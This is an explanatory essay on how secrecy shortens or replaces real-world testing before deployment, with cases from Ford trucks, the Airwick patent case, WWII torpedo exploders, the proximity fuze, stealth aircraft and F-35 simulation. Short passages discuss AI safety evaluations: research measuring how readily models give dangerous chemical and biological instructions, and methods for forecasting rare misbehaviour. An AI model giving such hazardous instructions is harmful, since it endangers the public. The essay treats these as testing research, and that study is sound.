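# How Confidentiality Shortens or Replaces Real-World Testing Before Deployment

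## What is real-world testing, and how can secrecy get in its way?

Real-world testing means trying a product with the people, conditions and opponents it will meet in use. Engineers also call it field testing, and armed forces call it operational testing. Carmakers, drug companies, software firms and weapons programs all do some before release, because use reveals faults that nobody thought to look for in a laboratory. But it can also reveal the product to outsiders, as when a photographer catches a prototype on a public road or a customer describes an unreleased app to a friend. Confidentiality means limiting who may know that a product exists, how it works or how it performed. A developer who wants it therefore has a reason to do less testing in the open, disguise the product, or test only a model of it.

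### Testing a pickup truck

For the 2015 model of its F-150 pickup, Ford replaced the steel body with aluminium and needed to know whether an aluminium cargo bed would withstand owners' use. It used three kinds of testing. Internal testing is done by the developer's own staff. Simulation uses a model or replica in place of the conditions of use, as when a laboratory rig shakes a truck to imitate a bad road. External testing is done by people who do not work for the developer. In 2011, according to Autoblog's *How Ford secretly used customers to test its aluminum F-150* (2014), Ford gave six pickups with the new bed to three fleet customers, including a Nevada gold mine. The customers drove the trucks more than 350,000 miles in a little over two years.

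That trial was both external and real-world, but a test can be one without the other. An outside engineer might inspect a truck bed on a laboratory bench, where it isn't in real use. One of Ford's own drivers can come close to real use by hauling a full trailer up a desert grade, with no outsider involved.

The customers found problems Ford had missed. Equipment World's *2015 F-150* (2014) reported that one driver saved time by repeatedly dropping a 40-pound pintle hitch, a heavy towing hook, over the tailgate, which bent the bed floor and eventually punctured it. Another dragged out chains whose hooks caught a panel on the tailgate and bent it upward. After these failures, Ford thickened the floor by about a sixth, added a crossmember beneath it, recessed the panel and devised the Pintle Drop, a laboratory test that simulates the falling hitch. Denis Kansier, the lead prototype engineer,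 told Equipment World that customer sites present conditions "we don't anticipate or can't replicate in our own testing".

Legislators have made similar distinctions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons program cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. The weapon must be tested in the field "under realistic combat conditions" to assess its fitness for "typical military users", which excludes a hand-picked crew of experts. The contractor's employees may not take part in conducting the test, except in roles they would also fill in combat, and an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines real-world testing of an AI system as temporary testing for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment".

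### Why developers want secrecy

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers prototypes, formulas and computer code. A company that lends a prototype to strangers without conditions puts that protection at risk. Companies usually address this with a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids testers from revealing what the company shares.

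A company can also lose the right to a patent if it tests a product with the public, without confidentiality agreements, too long before applying. In August 1976 the company Airwick gave 76 people in St. Louis an unreleased carpet deodoriser, some as a powder and some as granules, to use at home for about two weeks. None signed a confidentiality agreement. Airwick's inventors applied for a patent a little over a year later, and the law barred patents on anything in public use more than a year before the application. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, held in *In Re James A. Smith and James H. Mclaughlin* (1983) that the home trial was a public use, so the claims failed. The judges thought Airwick could easily have gathered its technical data "in their own facilities", and that the trial was really market research. They had a point, since Airwick's research director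 had noted before the trial that the powder vacuumed up more easily. Participants also found the granules harder to vacuum up, and reported that they bounced under furniture.

The ruling still allows outside trials. Use under an obligation of secrecy is not public use, and genuine experiments are exempt. The judges discussed an earlier dispute over brush-cutting chains. A trial that company engineers supervised at a dam site had not barred a patent, but a looser trial run by the sales department had. An inventor is safest filing for a patent before the trial, or else keeping the trial supervised and under contract.

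Carmakers hide new models for more commercial reasons. They want to avoid undercutting sales of current models and to build anticipation, according to Autoblog's *How and why automakers work hard to camouflage their cars* (2014). The article recalls the online backlash after unflattering photographs of unfinished Jeep Cherokee prototypes leaked. Armed forces keep weapons secret because an enemy who learns how a weapon works can copy it or prepare a defence. This fear surrounded the Mark 6 exploder, the secret firing device of American torpedoes in the Second World War.

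Sometimes the result of a test is itself dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how readily Anthropic's AI models would give instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A tester who gets a model to give such instructions then has them, and the developer has good reason to limit who sees them.

### What secrecy does to a test

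The most obvious effect of secrecy is fewer testers, since each one might talk. When Ford tested its 2015 Mustang undisguised at a racetrack, a supplier's employee tipped off a photographer, who hid in the bushes overnight and photographed the car. Barrick, a gold mine owner, ran about 700 Ford pickups and vans in Nevada, two of which were prototypes.

Secrecy can also shorten testing. The chief engineer of the Chevrolet Volt told Autoblog, "Every day it is not camo'd is another day of risk," and the same applies to any product outside the building. With AI models, secrecy can shorten the access window, the time an outside tester has with a product before its release. This is not inevitable, since Ford kept its aluminium beds secret and still left them with customers for years.

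Disguising a product can change the conditions of a test. Engineers first cover a new car's bodywork with hard plastic and foam, and the Mustang's chief engineer said he could not drive at 155 miles per hour with that camouflage on. Covers over the front end can also disturb the airflow that cools the engine. In The Autopian's *Here's how automakers develop test car camouflage to hide precious secrets*, a former car designer described an ongoing dispute between designers, who want to hide as much as possible, and test engineers, who want to hide as little as possible. But the man who designed the Mustang's disguise told WRVO's *Ford's Master Of Disguise Keeps Latest Models Undercover* (2014) that the extra layers did not affect the aerodynamics. The accounts may refer to different layers, because carmakers later remove the padding and leave only patterned vinyl so that they can test aerodynamics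 and wind noise. The F-150 trial also used a disguise. Each new aluminium bed sat on an ordinary 2011 steel truck, so customers tested the bed but not an aluminium cab.

A developer who cannot show the product to anyone can still simulate its use. Ford advertised 10 million miles of "combined real-world and simulated" durability testing for the new truck, a total that does not separate road miles from simulated ones. The 350,000 miles that customers drove would be 3.5% of it. AI developers can now base a simulation on real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a sample of real user traffic through an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. This brings simulation considerably closer to real use, but the recorded traffic comes from people who were using an earlier product. In weapons testing, the National Academies' *Statistics,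 Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) concluded that simulation does not substitute for operational testing.

Finally, developers may withhold from testers what they are testing and what would count as a failure, or withhold the results from everyone else. Ford did not tell its customers what was new about the trucks. Some drivers knew they had a prototype, according to a correction in Jalopnik's *Owners Didn't Know They Were Driving 2015 Ford F-150 Prototypes*, but not what was different about it. Mike Sena, a surveyor at the mine, noticed that a magnetic GPS unit would not stick to the side of his truck, but "we didn't put a whole lot of effort into trying to figure it ...", he said, according to *New aluminum F-150s secretly tested at Barrick mines*. A driver who knew the bed was aluminium might have reported the problem, since anyone with magnetic tools would run into it. But part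 of Ford's secrecy also improved the test by keeping the drivers' behaviour natural. People who know that a truck bed is experimental may well stop throwing hitches into it.

### Why the number of trials matters

Suppose a flaw shows up with probability *p* each time somebody tries the product, and that one trial has no bearing on the next. A single trial misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*. All of *n* trials miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one trial finds it is

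1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a flaw appears in 1% of trials, 20 testers who each run one trial have an 18% chance of finding it, while 300 testers have a 95% chance.

The same expression shows how little a clean record proves. If *n* trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, *p* is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting series of operations with no complications. They recommend it for *n* above 30. The table gives exact values, which matter for the smaller groups.

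| Independent trials | Chance of finding a 1% flaw | Chance of finding a 0.1% flaw | Upper bound on failure rate if no trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 0.6% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

If each of Ford's six trucks is counted as one trial, then even if all six had come back undamaged, Ford could not have ruled out a fault that would affect more than a third of its customers' trucks.

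Small tests have a better reputation in software, partly because of the formula. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to eleven studies of computer interfaces and found that a single user or evaluator had, on average, a 31% chance of finding any given problem. At that rate, five people find 84% of the problems. But they find fewer if some problems are much rarer than others. If half the problems have a 60% chance of showing up with each user and the other half have a 2% chance, the average is still 31%, but five users find only 54% of the problems, and nearly all the ones they miss are rare. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, a test of an office software suite with 15 people found 145 problems, 76 of which appeared for only one person, so testing with more people would very likely have found more problems.

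Jones and colleagues point out that developers typically evaluate an AI model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send deployed models billions a day. By the 3/*n* rule, a model with no failures in a thousand test queries could still fail on up to 0.3% of queries, or three million in every billion. To address this, they estimate the probability that each test query will produce the harmful answer, even when the model usually refuses. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the highest one likely in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the ones users will send.

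### When more testers add nothing

That assumption tends to fail in internal testing. When YouTube released an app for uploading videos from iPhones, between 5% and 10% of the videos arrived upside-down. *You don't know what you don't know* (Bock and Welle, 2014) explains that left-handed people usually hold a phone rotated by 180 degrees, and the app's developers were almost all right-handed. At a 5% rate, one upload from each of fifty randomly chosen users would have revealed the fault 92% of the time, while fifty right-handed developers could have uploaded videos for months without seeing it.

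The detection formula works by multiplying together chances of missing the flaw, and that is legitimate only if the trials are independent. Imagine a habit that 1% of users have and that triggers a flaw every time. Draw 20 testers at random and the chance that somebody has the habit is 18%. Now hire 20 people so alike that either all of them have it or none does. The chance drops to 1%, and it stays at 1% if the company adds another 280 of the same sort. Secrecy pushes developers toward exactly this kind of group, because the people easiest to trust with a secret are colleagues. (Bock and Welle blame unconscious bias for the upside-down videos, and do not mention secrecy.)

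Mileage can mislead in the same way. The two trucks at the gold mine supplied more than 150,000 of the 350,000 customer miles, and the same few surveyors drove much of that distance. By the hundredth week, more driving on those roads still gave good evidence about wear but little about what other owners might do.

### Telling secrecy apart from haste, cost and safety

A test may be missing for reasons other than secrecy, including haste, cost and safety. American law allows for haste. If the Defense Department puts a weapon into use before the final production decision, the U.S. Code calls for the test report to follow as soon as practicable. The defense secretary can also waive live-fire tests that would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces*. Other tests are ruled out by safety containment, which means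 keeping a dangerous product or trial away from people it could hurt. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (2015) noted that most tests of a ship's close-in missile defences are impossible with a crew aboard, and argued for an unmanned, remote-controlled ship because simulation had failed to reproduce many of the results. An outsider who saw only that the Navy had not fired missiles at a crewed destroyer might suspect secrecy, when the reason was the crew's safety.

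Three kinds of evidence can show that secrecy, rather than something else, kept a product from being tested in use. The most direct is a stated reason, preferably in a document from the time, because people who explain a failure later may find secrecy a more flattering excuse than a tight budget. The judges in the Airwick case similarly gave more weight to what the company had done than to what its inventors later swore they had intended. The second is a similar product, with a similar budget and deadline, that its developer did not keep secret and did test in use. The third is that the missing trials began soon after the product was unveiled, provided nothing else had changed.

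The evidence from the six Ford trucks is mixed. The F-150's program manager said Ford "did not want these customers to know what was different", so the silence about the aluminium was deliberate. But he next mentioned telling them to use the trucks like any others, which sounds as much like good experimental practice as like secrecy. He did not explain why there were only six trucks. Kansier had eleven prototypes in all, and cost could account for the small number. Ford also said it had never before given customers prototypes so far ahead of production, so the disguise seems to have made a real-world test possible. Secrecy more clearly interfered with testing the Mustang. The chief engineer said the camouflage prevented high-speed runs, and that obstacle was removed with the padding, so the effect was a delay.

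## What happened when secret weapons had little live testing?

American submarine crews had no chance to try out the Mark 6, their torpedoes' secret exploder, before they took it into combat in December 1941. Few had heard of it before that year. They found its faults, and those of the Mark 14 torpedo that carried it, by firing at Japanese ships. The last major repair came in the autumn of 1943.

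### How the Navy developed the exploder

Older torpedoes exploded when they struck a ship's side. By the 1920s battleships had armour there, and outer compartments to absorb the blast. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, responsible for the fleet's weapons, wanted a torpedo that would explode under the keel and break the ship's back. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and a coil in the exploder would produce a small voltage as it passed through the distortion. The bureau ordered its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, to start work on 30 June 1922, according to its official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II* (Rowland and Boyd, 1953).

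In May 1926 Newport fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an obsolete submarine, the L-8. The first passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the boat in two, according to Frank Blazich of the National Museum of American History, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Rowland and Boyd report only that the first shot succeeded. But an article for the Naval Submarine League describes photographs of both shots, and one shows only a trail of bubbles under the target. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, also counts one failure.

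The Navy did not fire another live warhead with a magnetic exploder at a target before the war. It kept testing with exercise heads, dummy warheads that let a torpedo float up for recovery. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that in these trials an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and testers counted a pass under the target ship as a success. Bill Vose, whose father was production officer at Newport, recalls in *The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes* (2004) that the station also checked whether the exploder triggered as it passed a simulated steel hull. Neither method could show whether the exploder would set off a real warhead at the right moment.

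The bureau hid the exploder even from its own fleet because it feared countermeasures and new hull designs. Ships received the Mark 5, a dummy that was identical except for the magnetic part. A small group at Newport did all the assembly and testing in seclusion. Vose, then a teenager living at the station, worked out what the group was making when they opened their painted-over windows in warm weather. According to an account quoted in a copy of Wikipedia's article on the site Knowledge (XXG), the Navy wrote a service manual but, for security, locked it in a safe instead of printing it.

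A warning came in 1939, when Newport reported premature explosions it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the bureau that the station's engineers were not using proper tests. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. In the summer of 1941 its chief, Admiral William Blandy, relaxed the secrecy enough to train selected officers and issue a limited number of exploders, but by then the fleet had no time for trials.

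### What two shots could show

One success in two shots suggests a success rate of 50%, but the uncertainty is enormous. An exact 95% interval leaves out any success rate *p* that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. At the lower limit, the chance of one or more successes in two shots is 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 0.025, so *p* = 1.3%

At the upper limit, the chance of one success or none is 2.5%:

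1 − *p*² = 0.025, so *p* = 98.7%

The trial was therefore consistent with the exploder having any success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Even two successes would have left the lower limit of that range at about 16%.

More shots off Newport would have narrowed the interval only for conditions there. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, and a ship changes that part most sharply where the earth's field points steeply downward, as it does in Rhode Island. Near the magnetic equator, the field is almost horizontal. The Navy measured the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis* at the equator in the early 1930s, but Matthews writes that the bureau was slow to grasp how much conditions varied around the world.

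### How the faults hid one another

The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crew set it. Its depth gear measured water pressure at the torpedo's skin, where fast-flowing water lowers the pressure, so the gear registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the exercise head. According to the torpedo historian Frederick Milford, the flow lowered the pressure there by almost the same amount, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. A stationary test in still water would not have exposed the error either, because it appeared only when the torpedo was moving.

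The bureau had also made the warhead heavier over the years without matching the change in the exercise head, so a torpedo armed for war ran deeper than the one Newport had tested. Fleet practice did little to reveal this, because crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either one. An exception came in 1938 off Coronado, California, when half of one destroyer command's torpedoes failed. Many came up from water 90 feet deep with mud on their heads, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling.

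In combat, a torpedo that ran too deep could not strike the hull, so the contact part of its exploder could not fire. The magnetic part was supposed to work under a ship, but early in 1942 the bureau advised crews to aim ten feet below the keel. The depth error made that twenty feet, where the exploder did not always fire and an explosion seldom did much damage. Sometimes the errors cancelled out, and a torpedo aimed at a ship's side went underneath and exploded there. The submarine *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes in December 1941 without a hit, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. On that patrol the captain had the magnetic part switched off, so a torpedo that ran under its target could not explode. The bureau first responded to such reports by blaming the captains.

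Newport's tests in October 1941 had already suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet deeper than set, but nobody told the submarine commands, and a general warning went out only on 29 April 1942. On 20 June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net. The holes showed an error of about eleven feet. The bureau criticised his method, then ran its own tests after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and acknowledged a ten-foot error on 1 August. Crews compensated by setting their torpedoes shallower. The bureau distributed alteration kits late that year, and in the second half of 1943 it began moving the pressure sensor inside the torpedo's body.

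Once torpedoes ran shallower, a fault in the magnetic exploder became apparent. A torpedo now entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, before reaching the hull, and could explode as much as 50 feet too early. Through a periscope this might look like a hit, which helps explain why submariners put the rate at about 10% of the torpedoes they fired and the bureau put it at no more than 2%. On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic part switched off. (Rowland and Boyd date the order to 24 July, but Milford, Blazich and Cox all give June.) Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder at Newport, kept it in use among submarines based in Australia until December, by Milford's account, or the following spring, by Rowland and Boyd's.

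That left only the contact mechanism to set off the torpedoes, and it often failed too. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker with her first two salvos. She then fired one torpedo after another at the motionless ship, but none exploded. Her captain claimed 12 hits from 15 torpedoes and took his last torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had three torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff on 31 August. Two exploded, and a diver recovered the third.

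The recovered exploder had bent guide pins. The same contact mechanism had worked in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 could reach 46. The force of impact rises with the square of the speed, so it had almost doubled, enough to bend the guide pins and stop the firing pins from setting off the charge. The force was greatest when a torpedo hit at a right angle, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. The Navy made the moving parts lighter, and by October 1943 the contact exploder was reliable.

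### Was secrecy the cause?

Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, gives other reasons for the lack of live tests: torpedoes were expensive, the bureau's budget was limited, and American industry couldn't build enough torpedoes. Each one cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter aircraft's airframe without the engine. Vose also remembers cost as the obstacle.

This explains two of the three faults well. The depth error did not depend on the secret exploder, and a smaller version of it affected the Mark 10, a torpedo the fleet had used for more than 25 years. The contact mechanism was not secret from the fleet either, because the Mark 5 dummy contained it. Finding the fault in that mechanism required firing a torpedo at full speed into something hard, and the Navy was reluctant to destroy one.

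Cost explains much less about the magnetic part. Rowland and Boyd write that budget cuts hurt the exploder project less than they hurt other underwater weapons. More importantly, the fleet's practice torpedoes already ran under ships. If crews had been allowed to fit the Mark 6 to them, they could have tested its magnetic sensor without destroying a torpedo or a target. Rowland and Boyd believe these exercises would have supplied "a large volume of tests". The trials could also have been held far from Newport, with the people who would use the exploder in war.

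Secrecy may even have made the device less reliable. The Mark 6's magnetic sensor fired the warhead indirectly, through a solenoid and lever that tripped the contact mechanism. Milford suspects the designers chose this awkward arrangement so that the dummy could share the same parts. Later versions sent current straight from the sensor's circuit to the detonator.

After more than a year and a half of war, however, Blandy wrote to Newport that much of the testing then under way could have been done years earlier, even with "relatively meager" peacetime funds. He blamed a lack of practical judgement at the station and in his own bureau. This is strong evidence that the budget does not fully excuse the lack of earlier testing, since Blandy was writing at the time and his criticism covered part of his own term as chief. But in the passage that Rowland and Boyd quote, he did not blame secrecy.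 He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

The mud at Coronado also suggests that secrecy alone didn't cause the failures. The fleet had found physical evidence of a fault in equipment it was allowed to see, and the bureau explained it away. The bureau might have treated bad results from the Mark 6 the same way. Milford thinks "draconian security" worsened an isolation that already existed, because Newport had held a monopoly on torpedo work since 1923 and New England interests wanted to keep the jobs there. He also notes that the German navy went to war with almost the same faults. A Montana State University study, *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), treats the American weapon as a "highly-technical, high-risk invention", which suggests that some failures were likely under any policy.

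NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, attributes much of the exploder's failure to peacetime cost-cutting, and some to excessive secrecy and poor communication with the fleet. That seems about right for the weapon as a whole, but secrecy deserves more of the blame for the magnetic part, because it kept the exploder out of exercises that the Navy was already paying for. Secrecy explains much less about why repairs took so long once crews were reporting failures from the Pacific.

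### A secret fuze that got many more firings

During the same years the bureau sponsored another secret weapon, the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell. It sent out radio waves and exploded the shell when the reflection from an aircraft grew strong enough, up to about 70 feet away. The bureau classified even the words "influence" and "proximity", and most workers who assembled the fuze did not know what it was for.

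The developers still test-fired the fuze. From September 1940 they dropped miniature radio tubes on concrete, spun them in centrifuges and shot them from guns. On 29 January 1942 they fired complete fuzes over water in 5-inch shells. After a five-mile flight, 52% went off as they neared the surface. The bureau had set its acceptance standard at 50%, which was very low for ordnance, because a fuze that failed half the time would still be far better than the clockwork fuzes then in use.

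The Naval Submarine League article notes that the torpedo exploder had also scored 50%, but in only two shots. If the January group held 100 shells, 52 successes would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 62%. The bureau ordered pilot production at once, and the trials became more realistic as production continued. In April 1942 the developers fired at a full-size aircraft hanging from a balloon, and later at chicken-wire replicas strung between towers, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*. A later batch of factory-made fuzes scored 70%.

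On 12 August 1942 the new cruiser *Cleveland* tested the proximity fuze against radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. Howeth (1963), who was aboard, recalls in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that only about a tenth of her gun crews had experience. The operators put the three available drones through every evasive manoeuvre they could, but four shell bursts destroyed them all on the first day. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship and weapons command, critics then complained that the researchers had wasted two days of a warship's time.

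Three drones alone would have been weak evidence, but the test firing continued. In October 1942 factories were delivering about 500 fuzes a day for use at sea, and the Navy flew 10% of each day's delivery to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, for testing. That meant about 50 trials a day, about 25 times the total number of live shots the magnetic exploder got before the war.

The safety standard was much stricter than the performance standard, allowing no more than one shell in a million to burst at the gun's muzzle. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that by firing alone would take about three million shots without a muzzle burst. The developers also tested the safety parts separately. They spun samples of a mercury switch that kept the fuze from firing too soon, handled them roughly and X-rayed them.

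The laboratory also sent scientists into the Pacific with the first shells to teach crews how to use them. The cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber with the fuze on 5 January 1943. That year, shells with proximity fuzes made up a quarter of the 5-inch anti-aircraft rounds fired and accounted for 51% of the kills, about three times as many per round as shells with older fuzes. For most of the first two years, the Allies let crews fire them only over water, so that the enemy could not recover a dud.

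The fuze shows that strict secrecy can coexist with extensive live testing, but the project had advantages over the exploder besides a greater willingness to test. The United States was preparing for war and then fighting one, and Merle Tuve, who ran the laboratory, told his staff to save time, not money. The bureau committed more than $50 million before anyone had tested the fuze against a real target. An experimental fuze cost $732, about one-fourteenth the price of a torpedo, and early firings could use open water as a target. Civilian scientists and dozens of companies worked on the fuze, while Newport had worked on the exploder with little outside help. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* repeats an estimate that the effort used about a quarter of the country's electronics manufacturing capacity.

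Japan's Type 93 torpedo is a closer comparison in some ways, because its developers worked mostly in peacetime, from the early 1920s to 1935. They kept it so secret that most sailors on the ships carrying it did not know its "secondary air tank" held oxygen. Yet Cox writes that the Japanese fired live torpedoes extensively at target ships, and that the Type 93 proved reliable in war. He also says that Japan put enormous resources into night torpedo attack. The Type 93 used a contact exploder, so its designers did not face the hardest part of Newport's problem.

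## How do armed forces test what they must hide?

The US armed forces keep their most sensitive weapons in special access programs, which restrict information beyond ordinary classification. Even someone with a top-secret clearance needs separate approval for each program. Security staff then "read in" the newcomer by explaining the secret and taking a signed promise to keep it. The Pentagon will not confirm that some of these programs exist. The rules also apply to test pilots, statisticians and outside reviewers, so a program's managers have few people they can ask to look for faults.

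### Flying only at night

The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, was subject to such rules for years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes how Major Al Whitley joined the program in 1980. A colonel asked him to stay at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and fly the A-7, an ageing attack jet, and wanted an answer before Whitley left the room. Whitley learned months later that the A-7 was a stand-in for a jet that Lockheed had not finished building. Outside his unit, only one person at Nellis, a two-star general, knew the unit's purpose.

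The Air Force based the F-117 at Tonopah, a remote airfield in central Nevada, and flew it only at night so that nobody would see it, according to EBSCO's reference article. The aircraft first flew in June 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Pilots then began making occasional daytime flights. The earlier lack of daytime flying was probably a small loss for an aircraft that would attack Baghdad at night. The secrecy was also expensive. Contractor jets carried most of Tonopah's 2,500 inhabitants in from Nellis every Monday and back every Friday. By 1988 newspapers had printed much of the story, and the Pentagon decided that total secrecy was no longer worth maintaining.

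Three F-117s had crashed by then and two pilots had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*. The evidence that secrecy caused the crashes is thin. The first crash, in 1982, came on takeoff after a mix-up in the pitch and yaw controls, which would have brought the jet down on any runway, even in daylight. Pilots had no simulator and no two-seat trainer, so each flew the F-117 for the first time alone. Haste probably explains this better than secrecy does. Under cold war pressure, the Air Force was training pilots while Lockheed was still developing the aircraft, and it had a unit ready for combat 59 months after the program began. Whitley found secrecy helpful when he aborted several takeoffs before his first flight, because no reporters or officials were there to hurry him.

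According to Airman Magazine's *Airframe*, the F-117 first saw combat in Panama in December 1989. Iraq's radar network was a much harder test. Whitley recalled hearing pilots say, before they attacked Baghdad in 1991, "I sure hope this stealth stuff works." They flew 1,300 missions in the Gulf War without losing an aircraft.

### Settings saved for wartime

A remote range keeps out photographers, but radio signals travel beyond it. Anyone with a good enough receiver can record the signals from a radar or jammer and start designing countermeasures. Armed forces therefore keep some settings, called wartime reserve modes, switched off in open exercises. A reserve mode might use an unusual radar frequency or a jamming pattern that a rival has never seen.

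Engineers can still try these settings in a shielded chamber or a simulator, but they can't see how the settings perform among real aircraft, in real weather, against people trying to defeat them. Crews also get less practice. The Mark 6 exploder also lacked realistic testing. Similarly, F-35 pilots avoid using some of the jet's functions on training ranges because that could reveal secrets, and they practise in a simulator instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*. Outsiders can't tell how often reserve modes fail when crews need them, because the results are secret too.

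### The F-35 simulator

The Navy built that simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland, so that the F-35 could finish its operational testing. Pilots sit in F-35 cockpits inside projection domes, and the simulator runs the same flight software as the aircraft. Other pilots can fly the enemy fighters.

The simulator was built mainly because open-air ranges could not fully test the F-35, though secrecy was also a reason. Derek Greer, who heads the Navy department responsible, told Perry (2023), in *Twisting Mettle*, that the threats on those ranges were neither dense nor complex enough to challenge an F-35. A TOPGUN instructor added that the aircraft playing the enemy there usually lack sensors that can track one. Smith (2018) wrote in a Navy presentation, *Joint Simulation Environment*, that a "significant percentage" of the test points could not be flown on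 open-air ranges. The simulator's director said a further benefit was that crews could train without worrying about adversaries watching.

The tests consisted of 64 trials, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an annual assessment by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Pilots defended against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. Test pilots had already flown real F-35s, in missions of up to eight aircraft, on open-air ranges where emulators imitated the radars of surface-to-air missiles.

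To validate the simulator, engineers compared its parts, and then the whole system, with data from F-35 test flights. These comparisons are a good check on the simulated F-35 but a weaker one on the simulated enemy, which is based on intelligence. Greer said his team had matched that intelligence "to the best of our ability". If the intelligence is wrong about a missile's range, every trial with that missile is wrong in the same way. Sixty-four independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 4.6% at 95% confidence, but that bound doesn't apply to trials that share one set of models.

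The F-35 program office took over the work from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. In its 2021 assessment, DOT&E wrote that the schedule had slipped by nearly a year for every year since, because the government team had underestimated the job. Three research institutions reviewed the project in May 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and people. Open-air trials ended that June, leaving only the 64 simulated trials in the test plan unfinished. Pilots flew them in September 2023, within three weeks of the program's executives accrediting the simulator "with limitations". The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in its models of the F-35 and of enemy weapons, but DOT&E judged that the testing would be adequate.

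The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, more than four years later than planned. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) attributes the delay to technical problems with the simulator and to the pandemic. The delay did little to slow production, and Lockheed had already built more than 900 of the jets under the label of low-rate production. Any fault that the trials exposed could therefore mean refitting hundreds of them. DOT&E's final report, which is classified, found serious shortcomings, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies*. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had to file a freedom-of-information request to get a redacted copy.

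### A replica with the wrong walls

In 2011 Navy SEALs had to rehearse a raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without alerting anyone there. They practised in the United States on what the CIA's *Minutes and Years* calls an "exact life-size replica". But Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden* reports that a chain-link fence represented the compound's concrete outer walls in the rehearsals.

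During the raid, the first helicopter dropped suddenly as it tried to land in the courtyard, and its tail hit a wall. A helicopter that descends into its own downwash can lose lift, an effect called settling with power. The military news site SOFREP cites a SEAL quoted in Sean Naylor's book *Relentless Strike*, who said that in rehearsal the air "bled through that chain link fence". In Abbottabad, the solid walls sent the air back up into the rotor. The pilot crash-landed softly enough that nobody was seriously injured, and a standby helicopter replaced the damaged one, according to Nellis Air Force Base.

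Time also blames the heat and the extra weight of the helicopter's stealth equipment, so rehearsing with solid walls might have revealed only part of the problem. None of these accounts explains why the builders used a fence. Secrecy is a good reason to rehearse on a copy, but it doesn't explain the fence, because a secret copy can have solid walls. The builders may have been short of time, or may not have thought that the walls mattered to the helicopters.

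### The Pentagon's independent test office

The military services have a stake in their own weapons passing tests, so if secrecy keeps everyone else out, nobody independent is left to judge the results. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide independent judgement, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains that the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and the law gives the office access to the department's records, including classified ones.

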